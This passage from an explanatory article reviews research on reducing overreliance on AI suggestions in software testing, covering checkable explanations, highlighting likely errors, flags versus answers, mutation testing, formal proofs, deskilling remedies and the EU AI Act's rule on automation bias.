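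They also gave some people the path in words, as a list like "left, up, right, up". This list contained the same information but took longer to check. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more. In another experiment with 76 people, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow or came with harder mazes.

Many explanations of AI advice are about as hard to check as the task itself. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that AI-written analyses did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending. In one of the datasets used by Berger and colleagues, expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Comments that restated assertions also did not help the programmers in Kaufman's study.

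A link to the specification sentence that determines the expected result would be a more useful explanation for a tester. In the shop example, the words "100 or more" next to an expected price of 100 would expose the mistake. Suppose such links cut the earlier 12-minute check to one minute and the check still finds half of the errors. Checking would then save time overall at any error rate above about 0.3%, instead of 4%.

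The link has to open the real specification, because a language model can misquote it. Linked explanations also don't help with omission errors, since a test the AI never proposed has no explanation to check. This use of explanations is inferred from the maze experiments and has not been studied in software testing.

### Marking the doubtful parts

An AI system could highlight the parts of its code or tests most likely to be wrong, so that people spend their time there. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tried this with 30 programmers at a technology company. Each fixed three faulty programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, with a different kind of highlighting for each:

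- none
- words to which the model had given a low probability when it generated them
- words that at least four of six other programmers had changed when they fixed the same code

The highlights based on other programmers' changes sped up the work. Those based on the model's probabilities often fell on correct code. For example, one program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every answer. The highlights based on programmers' changes marked only that zero, while those based on the model's probabilities marked ordinary words such as "class" and "return". A model can divide its probability among several correct next words, so a low probability doesn't necessarily indicate an error.

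The successful highlights were unrealistic, because a team rarely has six people who have already fixed the code. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, looked for a practical substitute. They trained small add-ons to language models, called probes, to estimate the chance that each line of generated code needs changing. They scored the estimates as follows, where p is the estimate for a line and o is 1 if the line needed changing and 0 if not:

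Brier score = average of (p − o)²

skill = 1 − (Brier score ÷ Brier score from always guessing the average rate)

If 10% of lines need changing, someone who gives every line a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A skill score of 0 means doing no better than that, and 1 means predicting perfectly. The best probes reached about 0.2, which would improve the Brier score in this example from 0.09 to 0.072. Their estimates are therefore better than a constant guess, but would miss many faulty lines and flag many sound ones. The study did not test whether the estimates help programmers.

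Even accurate highlights can lead people to miss a bug. In the base-7 program, deleting the highlighted zero made the code pass every supplied test, but the code still failed in one unusual case that neither the tests nor the highlight covered. A programmer who trusted the highlight would have had little reason to look for that failure.

### Pointing to a place instead of giving an answer

Highlights are one way to tell people where to look without telling them what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared these two kinds of help in a chess experiment, which they describe in an article republished by the Wharton School. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI system revealed the best move at critical moments. In others, it only flagged those moments as important, and in the rest it gave no help.

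Giving players the best move and showing them only a flag both improved play overall. Being given the move helped more at that moment, but on the following moves, without further help, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Players who saw only a flag improved less at that moment but also played better on the following moves. Experts made the best use of the flags, gaining over 70% of the benefit of being given the move. Weaker players gained less from a flag and often needed the answer.

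The researchers attribute the later mistakes to players thinking less once they had the answer. Another possible reason is that a computer's best move can lead to a position the player would not have chosen and does not understand. Either explanation could apply to a programmer who accepts code and then has to build on it. The article doesn't say how large the later losses were. The effects lasted for moves within a game, so they don't show a lasting loss of skill.

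In the shop example, the AI might flag "check an order of exactly 100" without giving an expected price. The tester would still have to work out the price of 90 from the specification, and couldn't accept a wrong one from the AI. Experienced testers would probably benefit most, as the chess experts did. The closest trial in software testing is Cai's study of a chatbot that suggested test ideas, but it had only ten participants and unclear results.

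Flags can also lead reviewers to overlook problems in unflagged places. Tufano's reviewers tended to comment on the same places when they started from the same list, and people who search marked mammograms can miss cancers elsewhere. A chess player has to choose every move, flagged or not, whereas a code reviewer can skip an unflagged line entirely. The chess AI was also extremely accurate, while a testing tool may fail to flag the place that matters. A team can reduce this problem by having reviewers search the code themselves before they see the flags, though this takes up some of the time the flags would save.

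### Checks that don't depend on a reader

People often miss some errors however carefully they read, so a team can also change what it asks them to judge. The simplest change is to have the AI derive expected results from the specification without seeing the code. Software testing experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues directly support this. Tests written from the task description alone detected more faults than tests written after faulty code, though the experiments involved no human testers. The method also needs a specification that covers the case, which many teams don't have.

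Mutation testing can show what a set of tests fails to check. A tool changes the program and reruns the tests, and if they all still pass, none of them detects that change. In the shop, the tool might change "greater than 100" to "100 or more". Tests for orders of 50 and 150 would pass either way, so the tool would reveal that no test checks an order of exactly 100. A tester who then worked out the right price for that order would find the defect.

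This makes mutation testing a good remedy for omission errors and for tests with weak assertions, but it does not show whether an expected result is right. Suppose the AI has written the shop's wrong test, which expects an order of 100 to cost 100. After the tool's change, the program returns 90 and the test fails, so the tool counts the change as detected and gives the wrong test a full score. Running the tests again for every change also takes computing time.

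Formal proof can check more than testing because it can cover every possible input. For the shop, a team could try to prove that the code charges 90% of the amount for any order of 100 or more. The proof would fail on the faulty code, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it looked.

Such proofs used to take so much expert work that few teams could consider them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked on the project with its partner Theorem, and in some cases Claude first fixed bugs it had found.

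A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The proofs for one library for RISC-V chips show that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, but they don't show that the results are correct. If someone wrote the shop's rule as the formal property "more than 100", the faulty code would pass the proof.

So someone must still check that the specification matches what the customer wants. Kaufman's programmers often misjudged formal-looking conditions, so reading a specification once may not be enough. Trying it on concrete cases, such as an order of exactly 100, would help. But a specification can be much shorter than the code and tests that depend on it, so people can concentrate their checking on the specification.

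### Introducing AI gradually

People who doubt themselves have less reason to overrule an AI system. *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself* (Shajari, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether working with AI under time pressure lowers self-confidence. Thirty computing students played Pac-Man alone for five minutes. An AI agent then took over and regularly asked them which way to go. They had unlimited time for each answer in one five-minute round and five seconds in another.

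Half of the students had the relaxed round first, and the other half had the rushed one. Afterwards, none of the 15 who began with the relaxed round agreed that their self-confidence had decreased, compared with eight of the 15 who began with the rushed one (p = 0.002). About 70% of the students said they trusted the agent, and trust was about the same in both groups.

The result suggests letting testers get used to a new tool before they have to use it close to a release date, which takes little effort. But the study measured confidence with a single statement, and not whether the less confident students played worse or accepted more wrong advice. In addition, the students were advising the AI, whereas testers mostly receive advice from it. The evidence supports gradual introduction as a way to protect confidence, and only indirectly as a way to reduce overreliance.

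Training could teach testers when to trust a tool if they practise on tasks with known answers and learn immediately which suggestions were wrong. So far, the re-analysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues offers only tentative signs that such feedback helps.

### Keeping skills in practice

Some remedies are meant to get people to do more of the work themselves while using AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 UK adults practise fraction arithmetic and then take a test without AI. All but a comparison group practised with an AI assistant that gave guidance by default and complete answers on request.

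Some participants got regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. Others could earn points for working independently. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no help or only general guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the complete answer. Another group got both feedback and points.

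| | Score without AI afterwards |
|---|---|
| Never had AI | 65% |
| AI only | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 67% |
| AI with points | 58% |
| AI with both | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). Both intervals reach 1, the value for no effect, and the results count as significant only because the researchers had planned one-sided tests. Points led people to use the assistant less but did not improve their scores.

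The feedback seems to have worked by weakening the habit of requesting complete answers. After requesting one complete answer, participants requested the next one too in 70% of cases without feedback and 56% with it. A testing tool could give similar feedback, for example by showing a tester that they had requested the expected result for 18 of their last 20 tests. However, access to AI did not significantly lower scores, so the experiment doesn't show that feedback prevents a loss of skill. It also covered only newly practised arithmetic in a single session, rather than professional skills over months.

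A stricter approach is to have the AI explain or give hints but withhold solutions. Maier and colleagues cite the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a tutor restricted this way prevented the fall in exam scores seen with the basic version. In Anthropic's trial with the Trio library, engineers who asked for explanations also learned more, but they had chosen to ask for them. Withholding solutions can discourage weaker learners, and people can get the solutions from another chatbot instead. The approach suits training junior testers better than urgent work by experienced ones.

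The argument for regular unaided practice comes largely from aviation. Since pilots' mental skills faded faster than their hand-eye skills, testers should practice working out expected results and diagnosing failures more than typing test code. A team might set aside one afternoon a month, or about 2.5% of working time. No study shows that testers need this practice or that one afternoon a month is enough.

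In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided results fell even though they still worked without AI nearly half the time. If AI caused the decline by reducing their effort, more unaided practice of the same kind might not help.

Drills with planted faults address effort more directly. In airport security, for example, software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and then shows screeners whether they found them. The early flight simulations by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh offer indirect support, since people noticed far more of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. In testing, the wrong suggestions that a team plants to measure reliance could also serve as drills, if testers learn afterwards which ones they missed.

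Such drills can also waste time. With the earlier figures, 12-minute checks of 100 suggestions take 20 hours. If the AI gets 2% of them wrong, the checks find one of the two errors and save ten hours of later work. Planting three more errors would give testers more reason to check, but the checks would still save only ten hours. Drills make most sense where a missed error harms the team much more than it harms the tester, or where they teach people a quicker check.

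### The EU's rule on automation bias

The EU's AI Act also addresses automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override or ignore its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

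High-risk systems include certain AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An AI tool that writes tests for an online shop would not normally qualify, but a team that builds a high-risk system will have to think about its users' automation bias. The duties do not yet apply, because an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

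Awareness alone probably changes behaviour only a little. The students in Skitka's flight simulation followed most of the computer's wrong recommendations despite a warning that it could be wrong. Skitka and colleagues later found in *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000) that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. After a warning, people may question the suggestions they see, but they still don't know what the system has left out.

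For identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires confirmation as well as awareness. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.
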